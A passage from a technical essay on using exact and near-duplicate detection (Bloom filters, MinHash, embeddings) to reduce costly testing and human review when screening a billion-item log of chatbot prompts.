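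A near-copy of a confirmed positive can differ from it in status, so matches should go straight to the expensive test instead of inheriting the verdict. This adds few tests when positives are rare. A thousand confirmed positives with 100 matches each would add 100,000 tests, or 0.01% of the number needed to test every item in the log individually.

Searching for exact copies can be very fast. *Data Portraits* (2023) used a Bloom filter, a compact table built from hashes, to check whether passages appeared in The Pile. The filter classified every passage correctly, as did a full-text search that took about 700 times as long. The task was easy, since the passages came either from The Pile or from newspaper articles published after it. A Bloom filter shows whether a passage is present but not where, so removing the copies would require another index. The screener would need MinHash or embeddings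 to find edited copies.

Grouping copies could also reduce human review, which is usually the most expensive stage. If the automated stages flagged 0.05% of the billion-item log, reviewers would have 500,000 items to read. At the 31% duplication rate measured in real chatbot prompts, reading one item per cluster would reduce that to about 345,000. This is an estimate from duplication rates, not a result from a working review system. Reading one item per cluster also carries the same risk as testing one representative, so reviewers should read several items from any cluster whose members differ in ways that could matter.

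Reviewers who cannot read everything could also use clusters to choose a more varied sample. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important categories. A random sample of flagged items would be mostly copies of the most common templates. Taking one item from each cluster would give an unusual request the same chance of review as a template with thousands of copies.
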